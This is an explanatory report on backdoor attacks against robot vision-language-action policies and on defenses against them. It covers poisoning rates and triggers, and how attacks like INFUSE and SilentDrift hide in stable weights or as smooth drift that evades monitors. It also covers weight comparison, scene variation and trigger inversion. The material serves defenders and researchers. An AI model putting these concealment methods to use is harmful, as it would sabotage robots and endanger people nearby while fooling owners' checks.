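Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies to carry out an attacker's chosen sequence of movements from start to finish. Their attack, BackdoorVLA, is part of *AttackVLA*, a benchmark that compares attacks on three models. The attacker poisons 4% of the training data, and the trigger combines an object on the table with the phrase "\*magic\*" in the instruction. A rollout counts as a success only if the robot performs the whole sequence.

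In simulation, OpenVLA performed the sequence in 75% of triggered rollouts on average, SpatialVLA in 52% and π0-fast, a version of π0 that represents actions as tokens, in 48%. OpenVLA performed it every time on LIBERO-Object but only 19% of the time on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10. Without the trigger, OpenVLA completed its tasks 88% of the time on average, SpatialVLA 61% and π0-fast 76%.

The phrase alone worked better than the object alone, averaging 67% against 46%, and better than the two together. Xu, Li and colleagues had found words to be the weaker trigger, although they poisoned a much smaller share of the data. Neither result shows that a builder can safely ignore one kind of trigger.

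Li and colleagues also tested BackdoorVLA on a Franka arm, a seven-joint research robot, running π0-fast. The ordinary instruction was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the trigger phrase, the arm was supposed to pick up a piece of fried chicken instead and put it either in a rubbish can or on the plate, depending on which of two altered policies it was running. Over 200 trials, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, and the success rate without the trigger was 60%.

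### Small errors that add up

A robot that throws away someone's lunch attracts attention. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, designed a backdoor whose effect looks like a near miss. It exploits action chunks in which each action is a change from the robot's current position. If *x* is the position and *u* the policy's action, then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *u*ₜ

When the attacker's training adds a small error *δ* to each action, the errors accumulate. After a chunk of *K* actions the hand is off by

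*E* = *δ*₀ + *δ*₁ + … + *δ*ₖ₋₁

An error of 1 mm per action adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 actions. By the time the policy processes a new image, the gripper may already have closed and missed the object. In the team's tests, attack success rose substantially when the chunk size increased from one action to just four.

The attacker contributes one poisoned demonstration per task, about 2% of the data. The trigger is a red dot that software adds to the image as the gripper nears the object. The attack's extra movement builds up smoothly, so a monitor that checks for jerks wouldn't detect it. On LIBERO without the dot, the tampered VLA-Adapter, a model with 500 million weights, succeeded in 95.3% of rollouts and the tampered π0 in 92.4%, each about one percentage point below the untampered model. The dot cut both success rates by about 93%, so π0 completed roughly 7% of its rollouts when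 it appeared. The reported rates are consistent with 500 rollouts for each group of tasks.

Xu, Shang and colleagues describe the drift as invisible to a human observer, but they support this with example frames and paths. Their score also measures only failed tasks, so it doesn't show whether the hand ended up where the attacker wanted it.

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker choose how the robot fails. Words in the instruction trigger the failure, which could be, for example, grasping with a set offset. The paper reports that the attack worked in simulation and on a real robot while largely preserving ordinary performance. Parts that are always gripped slightly off-centre could cost a factory more than an arm that obviously breaks down, because the problem might go unnoticed for weeks.

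### Publishers and data contributors

Of these attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE most clearly require control of the weights. Zhou, Wei and colleagues designed INFUSE to survive the user's fine-tuning. DropVLA, GoBA, BackdoorVLA, SilentDrift, State Backdoor and the SmolVLA attack need only poisoned recordings in someone's training data.

Some researchers doubt that contributing data is enough. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, argue that the two behaviours get in each other's way during training. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error, called the gradient. If **g**₁ is the direction that ordinary examples call for and **g**₂ the direction that poisoned examples call for, their agreement is

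cos(**g**₁, **g**₂) = (**g**₁ · **g**₂) / (‖**g**₁‖ ‖**g**₂‖)

A value near −1 means that learning one behaviour undoes the other. Chen and colleagues expect a negative value because a scene with a small trigger looks almost the same as one without it, yet the model has to respond with a very different movement. When they restricted the BadVLA attack to poisoned data, it produced the attacker's chosen action in only 13.1% of triggered tests on LIBERO-Spatial. BadNet, an older method from image classification, managed 4.5%. Success without the trigger also fell to between 4.5% and 17.5% under these methods, too low for anyone to deploy the robot. *BadVLA* had already found that simple data poisoning left policies that failed every task, with or without the trigger.

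GoBA and DropVLA succeeded, which shows that this conflict doesn't always prevent an attack. The difference is probably due to the quality of the poisoned examples. The *BadVLA* comparison paired poisoned images with random actions, which give a model nothing consistent to learn. GoBA used human operators' complete demonstrations of a sensible task, and DropVLA changed only the gripper command. Both research teams that reported the collapse were also presenting their own attacks, so they had little reason to tune the simple version until it worked.

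Data poisoning is less certain to work on a large base model. DropVLA's 0.31% was one or two recordings in a set of 432, but the same share of OpenVLA's 970,000 training recordings would be about 3,000. GoBA's one in ten would be 97,000. Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned recordings to reach their 1% of the 22,900 in LeRobot's community dataset. They leave open whether the share or the absolute number matters. They cite research on language models in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough across a wide range of model sizes. If robot policies behave similarly, large datasets offer less protection than these percentages suggest. For now, the demonstrated risk is greatest for a builder who adds a stranger's recordings to a small set of their own.

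Someone who publishes a checkpoint can plant a backdoor much more easily than someone who only contributes training data. The publisher can make poisoned recordings, choose their share of the training data, train and test several versions, and upload the one whose backdoor is hardest to detect. The published success rates for data-only attacks may therefore be lower than what a patient publisher could achieve with the same methods.

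### From simulation to real arms

The table shows what the attacker needs in each attack, where the figures come from and what the researchers counted as success.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Trigger | Where researchers measured it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Control of the weights | Pixel block, mug or stick | Simulation | Loss of task success |
| State Backdoor | Poisoned data; control of the starting pose | Starting pose | Simulation; SO-101 arm | Task failure |
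| SmolVLA attack | Poisoned data; a word in the instruction | "!Imperio" | SO-101 arm | Task failure |
| DropVLA (TabVLA) | Poisoned data | Red dot, word or both; blue cube on the real arm | Simulation; Franka arm | Gripper opens within 0.05 seconds, in simulation |
| GoBA | Poisoned data | Labelled box | Simulation | Robot completes the attacker's goal |
| BackdoorVLA | Poisoned data | Object and phrase | Simulation; Franka arm | Robot performs the whole chosen sequence |
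| SilentDrift | Poisoned data | Red dot near the moment of grasping | Simulation | Loss of task success |

Li and colleagues give the clearest warning about simulated results. They tested the TabVLA attack on π0-fast both in simulation, where it scored 94% with a visual trigger, and on a Franka arm, where it scored 20% with a blue cube as the trigger. Several of them had developed TabVLA, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

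Part of the gap could come from the scoring. Li and colleagues counted the trials in which the arm stayed still throughout. That is a strange measure for an attack that opens the gripper, and it could miss some dropped objects. But they used it in both settings, so it doesn't explain the whole gap.

The triggers are a more likely cause. Software adds DropVLA's red dot, SilentDrift's red dot and BadVLA's pixel block to the image after the camera has taken it, always in the same colour and, in DropVLA's case, in exactly the same place. To use such a trigger on a real robot, an attacker would have to tamper with the camera feed, and someone with that much access could probably send false images or commands without a backdoor. A real object's apparent size, position and brightness change as the arm and its wrist camera move. Xu, Li and colleagues report that their attack still had some effect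 on a Franka arm under these conditions. But they also found that a displaced dot works badly in simulation, which suggests why a real cube would be less dependable.

Digital triggers still matter to a builder. They show that a model can learn the association from very few examples, and a publisher could train the same behaviour with photographs of a real object under many conditions. The mug and the labelled box are closer to a usable trigger, though their appearance varies less in a simulator than it would in a real kitchen. Text triggers avoid this problem because "!Imperio" has the same characters in a laboratory and in a warehouse. This may partly explain why Bühler and Schutera got such a complete effect on real hardware.

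Weak policies can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues scored BadVLA by the share of triggered rollouts that failed, and they warn that some of those failures may be unrelated to the trigger. SpatialVLA, for example, completed only 19% of its ordinary LIBERO-10 rollouts after BackdoorVLA's training, so an attack on it would score 81% by this measure even if the trigger had no effect.

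### When another team repeated the attacks

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested four published attacks on SmolVLA. It used two public datasets recorded with a low-cost robot arm, the SO-100. One dataset covers sorting cubes, and the other covers picking up and placing objects. The table gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, which fell when ordinary inputs triggered the malicious behaviour.

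| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Cube sorting: attack / clean | Pick and place: attack / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 86% / 99% | 74% / 99% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 38% / 100% | 82% / 100% |
| TabVLA | 2% | 38% / 86% | 73% / 56% |
| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

State Backdoor worked on both datasets, although less well than the success rate of about 90% originally reported on the pick-and-place data. BadVLA worked on only one dataset. Syeda and Elmahallawy count TabVLA as a failure despite its 73% success rate, because the model often misbehaved without the trigger too. SilentDrift had no effect.

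These results are a useful check on the near-perfect scores in the original papers, but they don't refute them. Syeda and Elmahallawy scored the attacks on the actions the model predicted for 100 recorded frames, without having a robot carry them out. This kind of test might miss SilentDrift, which relies on errors that are tiny at each step and harmful only in total. BadVLA's inventors assumed the attacker fully controls training, so a version that poisons a fifth of the data may not be the same attack. Syeda and Elmahallawy also compared the old attacks with three new ones of their own, so they may have spent less effort on getting the old ones to work.

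The failed attacks still matter for judging the risk from data contributors. Someone who uploads poisoned recordings doesn't know which model a builder will train on them or what other data the builder will add, and an attack that worked on OpenVLA in a simulator may do nothing to SmolVLA on a physical desktop robot. A malicious publisher, however, can see that an attack failed before anyone downloads the model, and so loses only some computing time.

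### Which physical harms researchers have shown

Researchers have used backdoors to make one real robot arm lock into a pose, another let go of what it was carrying, another put food in a rubbish can instead of moving a cup, and several fail at their task after starting from a particular pose. These were desktop or research arms handling light objects in controlled surroundings. In simulation, backdoors also made arms move a box with a toxic label and narrowly miss objects.

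Li and colleagues made a real robot arm crash into a rubbish can without using a backdoor, by placing in the scene a printed pattern that confuses an untampered model. An attacker may therefore be able to make a robot lose control without tampering with its supply chain.

Injuries to people remain an inference, and the examples in three papers are hypothetical. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes a robot that suddenly drops a knife. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that picks up a knife and hurts someone, and Guo and colleagues mention an arm that moves unpredictably towards a person.

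A dropped knife requires the least extrapolation from the simulated results. A backdoor that opens the gripper does not need to recognise what the gripper holds, so an arm that drops a piece of chicken could drop a knife or a pan of hot oil in the same way. A badly placed part or a gripper that comes down a few centimetres to one side also requires only modest extrapolation. How dangerous either would be depends on the size of the arm and whose hand is nearby.

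A deliberate attack on a person would be much harder. The robot would have to find someone, follow them as they moved and hit them hard enough to cause harm. The demonstrated backdoors dealt with easier cases, such as a box on a table or a fixed sequence of actions in a familiar scene, and the full sequence worked in only half of the trials on the Franka arm. For the models people download today, the well-supported danger is that an arm drops or misplaces an object, or collides with something, while a person is within reach.

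## Whether fine-tuning on one's own data removes a backdoor

Most builders fine-tune a downloaded policy before using it. They can reasonably hope that this also removes any backdoor, because fine-tuning changes the weights and nothing in their own recordings reinforces the hidden behaviour.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakens some backdoors. Zhou and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in OpenVLA, fine-tuned each tampered model on clean recordings and tested it again. BadVLA's attack success rate (ASR) averaged 31.7% across the four LIBERO groups, compared with at least 91.5% in its inventors' main tests on OpenVLA, and BadNet's averaged 7.8%.

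An ASR of 31.7% is still a problem for a robot's owner. On LIBERO-Object, the fine-tuned BadVLA model succeeded in 95.5% of rollouts without the trigger and 60.6% with it. On LIBERO-Goal, the gap was much smaller, at 75.5% and 67.8%, yet the ASR was 22.9%. The formula compares the tampered model with a clean model that succeeded in 95.5% of rollouts, so part of that ASR arises because the tampered model performed worse even without the trigger.

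### Why BadVLA's inventors found that it persists

*BadVLA* reports nearly the opposite result. It backdoored a model trained for one LIBERO group, then fine-tuned it on each of the other three. Before fine-tuning, the model failed every task in the new group. Afterwards, it completed 70% to 100% of ordinary rollouts, and the ASR was 71.2% to 100%. The paper's averages of 90.6% to 97.9% include the original group, where the model needed no further training. Without that group, they are 87.5% to 97.7%.

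The backdoor in *BadVLA* probably survives clean fine-tuning because the attacker controls that training too. The attack on OpenVLA alters the projector, the small network that passes image information to the language model. The attacker then freezes the projector, so that training can't change the weights that contain the backdoor, and trains the rest of the model on clean data for 30,000 steps. *BadVLA* doesn't specify whether the projector stayed frozen during the later training on new groups. If it did, the test is weak evidence of what happens when a user trains the model normally.

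Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker loses all influence once the base model is public. That is much closer to what happens when a builder downloads a checkpoint from a hub, so their lower figure for BadVLA is more relevant.

### Hiding a backdoor where training changes little

INFUSE, the attack that Zhou and colleagues designed, takes advantage of the fact that fine-tuning changes some parts of a model far more than others. For a part *i* with *N*ᵢ weights, the average change is

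*D*ᵢ = (1/*N*ᵢ) Σ |*θ*ᶠ − *θ*⁰|

where *θ*⁰ is a weight before fine-tuning and *θ*ᶠ is the same weight afterwards. The team measured this on OpenVLA-OFT after fine-tuning it on LIBERO tasks and on recordings from a real robot. The vision encoders, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the small network that reads the joint positions.

A tiny average change could still matter in a backbone with billions of weights, so the team added two other measures. One emphasizes changes to the weights that most affect the model's errors. The other compares each part's output on the same inputs before and after training. The backbone was also stable on the combined score. This makes sense because a new task requires new movements, but objects such as mugs look much the same from one kitchen to another.

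The attackers then trained only the stable parts on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned demonstrations. When a user later fine-tunes the model, most of the change happens in the action head, and the backbone still reacts to the trigger.

Low-rank adaptation probably offers no better protection, because only the small added matrices could counteract the backdoor.

The table shows the average ASR after clean fine-tuning. SimplerEnv is a simulator for testing policies made for real robots.

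| Model and test | Untampered model's success without the trigger, by task or group | BadVLA's ASR | INFUSE's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO | 95.1–98.1% | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 92.0–98.8% | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 16.7–100% | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | 18–46% | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The OpenVLA result is the most alarming. After the user fine-tuned it, the model completed 92.2% to 98.0% of ordinary rollouts but no more than 5.4% of those with the trigger. π0.5 did somewhat better on LIBERO-Spatial, completing 20.6% of triggered rollouts.

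Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor's location affects whether it survives fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 42.2% when they had trained the backdoor into the whole OpenVLA model, 95.3% when they had put it only in the stable parts, and 10.8% when they had put it only in the parts that change most. The 10.8% figure overstates what remained of the backdoor. On LIBERO-Object, the model with the backdoor in the changeable parts succeeded slightly more often with the trigger than without it (77.5% against 76.0%), but its calculated ASR was still 15.3% because the policy had become worse overall. Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor from an action head, but an attacker can put it elsewhere.

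A backdoor's location doesn't fully explain whether it survives fine-tuning, however. BadVLA alters the projector, one of the stable parts, yet its backdoor still faded. This may be because BadVLA only makes the projector's output for triggered images differ from what the rest of the network normally receives, without training the model to make a particular wrong movement. Further training may make the network better at handling those inputs.

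A separate team has since confirmed that INFUSE persists through clean fine-tuning. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, reproduced the attack on OpenVLA while developing a method of detecting triggers. After clean fine-tuning, their model succeeded in 488 of 500 ordinary rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial and 490 of 500 on LIBERO-Object. With the trigger present, it failed all 500 on each, just as it had before the fine-tuning.

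### What 88.9% means on a real arm

The Franka figures need more care, because the untampered policy was poor at its tasks. In one of them, the arm had to pick up an object and put it in a box. The untampered model succeeded in 18% of attempts, with or without the trigger object in view. The INFUSE model succeeded in 18% without the trigger and 2% with it, so

ASR = (1 − 2/18) × (18/18) = 0.889

The robot failed 82 times in 100 without the trigger and 98 times in 100 with it, so the trigger changed the outcome of about 16 attempts in 100. An ASR of 88.9% therefore makes the attacker's control over the robot seem greater than it was.

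The effect is probably real. The percentages are all whole numbers, so each probably comes from about 100 attempts, and a drop from 18 successes to two would rarely happen by chance. The evidence is clearest in the task of knocking over an object, where success fell from 44% to 8%. In the third task, covering an object with a towel, it fell from 23% to 6%. Averaged over the three tasks, the trigger lowered success from 28.3% to 5.3%.

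These results show that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning and still affect a physical robot. None of the policies tested was competent, so the results don't establish whether a backdoor would reliably sabotage a robot running a competent policy.

### Compressing images, resetting modules and pruning

If further training doesn't remove a backdoor, a builder might try to blur the trigger or repair the weights directly. JPEG compression discards fine detail from each camera image before the policy receives it. At 20% quality, it lowered INFUSE's attack success rate on LIBERO only from 95.3% to 87.5%. Random noise, at the strongest level tested, lowered it to 91.5%. Fu and colleagues applied both defenses to their own copy of INFUSE, and the robot still failed every triggered rollout.

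Both methods suit triggers that consist of a faint pattern of pixels. They are less useful when the trigger is an object such as a blue mug, which remains recognisable after heavy compression. A policy that could no longer recognise the mug would also struggle with its ordinary tasks. Changing the image also has no effect on a trigger word or a starting pose.

Resetting modules means returning some parts of the network to their values in a clean copy. Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the modules, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 90.4%. Fu and colleagues reset the 20% that differed most from the clean base model, and the ASR averaged 60.1%. It was 20.9% on LIBERO-Spatial, 37.3% on LIBERO-Object, 83.2% on LIBERO-10 and 98.9% on LIBERO-Goal.

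The two teams score attacks slightly differently, but not enough to explain that gap. They may have reset different modules. Resetting can evidently do more than the INFUSE experiments showed, but a repair that works on one group of tasks and fails on another is unreliable. Resetting also requires a clean copy of the base model, and a builder who has one would do better to discard the suspect model and fine-tune the clean copy.

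Pruning removes neurons that seem unnecessary. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a version called fine-pruning, in which the defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then trains the rest. The method assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that contribute little to the model's other behavior.

Fu and colleagues found that pruning ruined the robot's ordinary skills. On LIBERO-Spatial, the pruned INFUSE model failed all 500 rollouts run without the trigger. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeded in 43% of 179 rollouts without the trigger and none of 149 with it, so pruning had destroyed more than half of the useful behaviour without any sign of removing the backdoor. Some of these runs were incomplete. Gentler pruning might do less damage, but a builder cannot find the right setting without knowing the trigger.

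### Training longer, training harder or changing the robot

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more fine-tuning would eventually remove a backdoor. Their backdoor makes the robot pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate. They planted it in OpenVLA-OFT by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations, then fine-tuned the model on clean data. Each figure comes from 500 rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial.

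| Clean fine-tuning | User's task completed, no trigger | Attacker's task completed, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

The first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered the attacker's success rate by nine percentage points, and the next 4,000 lowered it by four more. The policy also got worse at its ordinary tasks. If fine-tuning reduced success on the attack and on ordinary tasks by the same proportion, this general decline would account for about a third of the total drop in the attacker's success. Huang and colleagues did not restrict their backdoor to the stable parts of the model, as INFUSE does, so careful placement may not be the only way to make a backdoor survive fine-tuning.

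Five thousand steps is not very long compared with the 30,000 in BadVLA's clean stage, and a much longer run might work better. The nearest evidence comes from *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which tested a model that searches for text documents. Up to 30 passes through 27,500 clean examples left a gap of about 23 to 30 points between the quality of answers with and without the trigger, even when the researchers first pruned 30% of the weights. A search model is very different from a robot policy, but this result does not support the idea that longer fine-tuning alone removes a backdoor.

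Chen and colleagues offer a reason why fine-tuning on one's own data might not remove a backdoor. Training mostly changes the weights that help with the new task. If an attacker stores the backdoor in weights that the new task hardly uses, training on clean recordings will barely change them, however long it lasts.

Training that changes much of the backbone should be more effective at removing a backdoor. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a different kind of attack, in which printed patterns confuse an untampered model. The researchers designed the patterns using the vision-language models that robot policies are built on. The patterns failed against π0.5, whose developers had changed a large share of the weights in its PaliGemma backbone. The retraining may not fully explain this failure, because the paper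 also attributes it to π0.5's flow-matching head, which may smooth out disturbances.

The developers of a VLA model may erase a backdoor inherited from a poisoned backbone during their own heavy training. That training doesn't protect someone who downloads a copy of π0.5 that an attacker altered after the developers finished it. INFUSE still had an attack success rate of 85.9% on π0.5 after the user's fine-tuning, because that fine-tuning was far lighter than the developers' training. Retraining every weight from scratch would remove any backdoor in the download, but it would also erase the pretrained capabilities the user wanted.

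Fewer experiments have tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning for a different robot. In the closest test, Zhou and colleagues planted a backdoor in SpatialVLA using simulated LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned the model on recordings for another arm, the WidowX. On three of the four test tasks, even the untampered model succeeded less than 30% of the time, which makes the ASR hard to interpret. The result is more convincing on the fourth task, putting an aubergine in a basket, where the backdoored model succeeded 96% of the time without the trigger and never with it. These experiments didn't include a two-armed robot or a humanoid, whose new cameras and joints might require larger changes in the backbone.

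The content of the user's recordings may matter more than the length of training. The recordings in the INFUSE tests never showed the trigger, so they contained nothing that contradicted the backdoor. If a user's demonstrations happened to show the arm working correctly with the trigger in view, such as a blue mug on the table, fine-tuning would directly train the model against associating the mug with the backdoor behavior. *TMT* supports this idea. Training on matched scenes with and without the trigger restored success in triggered rollouts to between 92.2% and 95.5%, but the defender had to know the trigger first.

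### The practical rule

Builders should assume that a fine-tuned policy keeps any backdoor in the downloaded checkpoint. A high success rate after fine-tuning doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the backdoored INFUSE models also had high success rates. Checking a model's origin and files therefore matters just as much to builders who plan to fine-tune it.

Recording demonstrations with varied household or workshop objects in view is still worthwhile. It takes little effort, tends to make a policy more robust anyway, and might weaken a backdoor if its trigger is one of those objects. But the demonstrations can't cover every object, word or pose that an attacker might have chosen.

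If a builder has good reason to distrust a base model, the dependable remedy is to get a trusted copy and repeat the fine-tuning, which takes less than a day for OpenVLA. The builder can reuse their own recordings but needs to retrain any low-rank matrices, because they were fitted to the suspect model's weights.

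## Testing a downloaded model before it controls a robot

Builders usually try a new checkpoint on a benchmark or a few dozen of their own tasks. These tests show whether the policy can do the job, but they can't reveal a backdoor if none of the scenes contains the trigger. Fu and colleagues tested their copy of the BadVLA attack in 500 rollouts per LIBERO group, with and without the trigger. The tampered OpenVLA model completed 94.0% to 98.6% of the rollouts without the trigger and none of those with it.

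### How many blind rollouts it would take

Suppose the trigger is an everyday object that happens to appear in a fraction *p* of test scenes, and that it always works. The chance that *n* rollouts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the builder needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of test scenes that contain the trigger | Rollouts needed | Time at two minutes each |
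|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| None | No number is enough | – |

The last row applies to an invented word such as "!Imperio" or a printed pattern that nobody in the building owns. It can also apply to tests in simulation. Simulated rollouts take few resources to run, but a simulator contains only the objects its developers put in it.

Real triggers don't always work. If a trigger works one time in five, *p* falls to a fifth of its value, and the builder needs 1,497 rollouts instead of 299. The builder also has to recognise the backdoor when it activates. With *p* at 1%, about three of the 299 rollouts would contain the trigger. A policy that normally succeeds 95% of the time would also fail about 15 times for ordinary reasons, so the builder would have to notice that three of about 18 failures had an object in common.

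### Comparing weights and settings with the original

If a model is meant to be an identical copy of the official one, matching digests confirm that it is. Digests can also differ for harmless reasons, such as an uploader splitting the weights into different files. If they differ, the builder can load both checkpoints and compare each tensor (a named block of weights). The tensors should have the same names and shapes, and in a plain copy their values should be identical.

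This comparison has to include every weight. Dabholkar and colleagues had an AI agent plant a backdoor in ShieldGemma 2, a vision-language model that screens images, and the agent changed only 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights. Comparing 10,000 randomly chosen weights would have given about a 3% chance of finding a changed one.

If the uploader changed the number format, the builder can convert the official weights the same way and compare them with the download. A fine-tuned model is harder to judge because it differs from its base in many places for legitimate reasons, and the largest differences are not necessarily the dangerous ones. When Fu and colleagues reset the 20% of modules that differed most from the clean base, BadVLA's attack success rate still averaged 99.9%.

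The action statistics, which convert the model's standardized outputs into movements, need the same check. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed successful LIBERO demonstrations, keeping the recorded actions the same on the model's standard scale but converting them back into movements with another LIBERO dataset's statistics. Success fell from 28 of 28 replays to 2 of 28 on LIBERO-Goal, and from 26 of 26 to none on LIBERO-Spatial.

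The size of the error follows directly from the two sets of statistics. If the correct limits for one direction of movement are *a* and *b*, the download's limits are *a′* and *b′*, and the model's output *z* lies between 0 and 1, the movement changes by

Δ = (*a′* − *a*) + *z*[(*b′* − *a′*) − (*b* − *a*)]

With the correct limits of ±2 cm, an output of 0.75 gives Δ = −2 + 0.75 × 4 = 1 cm. If someone doubles the limits to ±4 cm, as in the earlier example, the same output gives Δ = −4 + 0.75 × 8 = 2 cm, so the hand moves twice as far. A builder can calculate this before running the model. Tai's replays had no policy using camera images to correct the arm, so a live robot might recover from a small error. Correct statistics rule out only this problem.

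### Comparing actions with a trusted model

Often there is no exact original to compare against, for instance when a stranger has fine-tuned GR00T for a popular arm. The builder can still compare the download with a policy they trust for the same robot. With the arm switched off, the builder gives both models the same recorded images, instructions and joint readings, then compares the predicted actions. On live robots, the two arms would soon move differently and their cameras would record different scenes, so the models would no longer receive the same inputs.

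Models with a flow-matching head start each prediction from random numbers, so the builder should average several predictions or, for two models of the same design, use the same random seed. It also helps to add up the movements in each action chunk and compare where the hand would end up, because a backdoor like SilentDrift makes errors too small to notice in a single action.

This comparison is good at finding faulty conversions, wrong statistics and missing processor files, but it will probably miss a backdoor when run on ordinary recordings. Dabholkar and colleagues tampered with vision-language models, and the altered models gave the same answers as the originals on 97% to 100% of ordinary inputs.

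Compressing the downloaded and official models before comparing them may expose a crude edit. A download that breaks under compression when the official model doesn't is suspicious. At 8 bits per weight, the untouched vision-language models still worked, but the tampered versions of QwenGuard and Qwen2-VL agreed with the originals on at most 5% of inputs. A download that keeps working may still contain a backdoor, however. One tampered version of ShieldGemma 2 still agreed with the original on 98% of inputs, and its backdoor still worked every time.

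A tampered policy may also perform worse at its normal tasks. Fu and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare a clean π0.5 with one that contained the BadVLA backdoor. Without the trigger, the tampered policy put strawberries in a bowl in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 for the clean one, a gap that chance would rarely produce. On a task with blocks, it succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 30 of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. With the trigger, the tampered policy succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts on each task.

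### Changing the scene on purpose

The builder can deliberately test likely triggers, such as objects that will be near the robot, ways people might phrase an instruction, and poses from which the arm might start. Objects should be tested in different states. *FlowHijack* (2026), an attack on policies with flow-matching heads, gives an upside-down cup and an open drawer as possible triggers, so a test with the cup upright could miss the backdoor.

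A trusted model makes the results much easier to interpret. If *x* is the plain scene, *x′* is the same scene with one change, *g* is the download and *f* is the trusted model, the builder can calculate

*E* = [*g*(*x′*) − *g*(*x*)] − [*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)]

*E* is the difference between the change's effect on the downloaded model and its effect on the trusted model. Suppose that adding a red cup shifts the trusted model's predicted hand position by 2 mm and the downloaded model's by 40 mm in the same direction. *E* is then 38 mm, and the cup is worth investigating. The two models can have different designs, as long as their actions are in the same units. An attacker who tampered with one model is unlikely to have put the same trigger in the other.

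With 30 objects, ten wordings and five starting poses, changing one of these at a time takes 45 tests. Syeda and Elmahallawy showed that a backdoor can require several conditions at once, and a model with such a backdoor could pass all 45. Testing every combination takes 1,500 tests, or 50 hours of rollouts at two minutes each. The builder can do most of this testing with the arm switched off, by photographing each object with the arm in each pose and pairing each of the 150 photographs with all ten wordings. OpenVLA makes about six predictions a second, so it would process the 1,500 combinations in roughly four minutes.

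The photographs should cover several stages of the task. DropVLA's trigger, for example, appeared only after the arm had lifted an object, so photographs of the opening scene would not have revealed that backdoor.

Anything suspicious then needs repeated rollouts on the real arm, at low speed and with nobody in reach. The number of rollouts depends on how often the policy normally succeeds. If it succeeds 95% of the time, three failures in a row with the same object would happen by chance about one time in 8,000. If it succeeds only half the time, three in a row would happen one time in eight, and the builder would need ten consecutive failures to get below one in 1,000. Even with that threshold, there would be about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm across 45 separate tests.

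### Searching for the trigger by computation

Deliberate variation works only if the builder thinks of the right trigger. Trigger inversion tries to work it out from the model itself. For an image classifier, the defender picks a label such as "dog" and looks for a mask *m*, which selects pixels, and a pattern *t*, which replaces them:

*x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*t*

An optimiser adjusts *m* and *t* until the model labels every altered image "dog", while keeping the mask as small as possible. The defender repeats this for each label. If a few pixels are enough to produce "dog" but every other label needs a large patch, the model probably has a backdoor.

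The largest body of evidence on detecting backdoored models comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to tell them from clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors often failed when the teams moved them from one kind of model to another, and some did well on one set of image classifiers but badly on the next. Clean models also caused false alarms, because they learn shortcuts that a small pattern can exploit.

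Unreliable backdoors can be harder to find than reliable ones, and one that works half the time could still harm a robot's owner. In one TrojAI round on language models, the four leading detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. When the organisers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, performance in the worst case dropped to roughly that of guessing.

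Searching for trigger words is difficult because an optimiser can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner instead samples text from the suspect model, which may have memorised some of the attacker's training examples, and looks for recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of the six models tested, which had a backdoor for writing insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

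A search may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in backdoored language models. But an attacker can counter this by training the model to behave normally on inputs that closely resemble the trigger.

Methods built around class labels don't work directly on models that connect images and text, which are the models most similar to a VLA model's backbone. These models have no list of labels to check. *InverTune* (2025) explains that in models like CLIP, which place pictures and captions in a shared space, a backdoor depends on the relative positions of embeddings.

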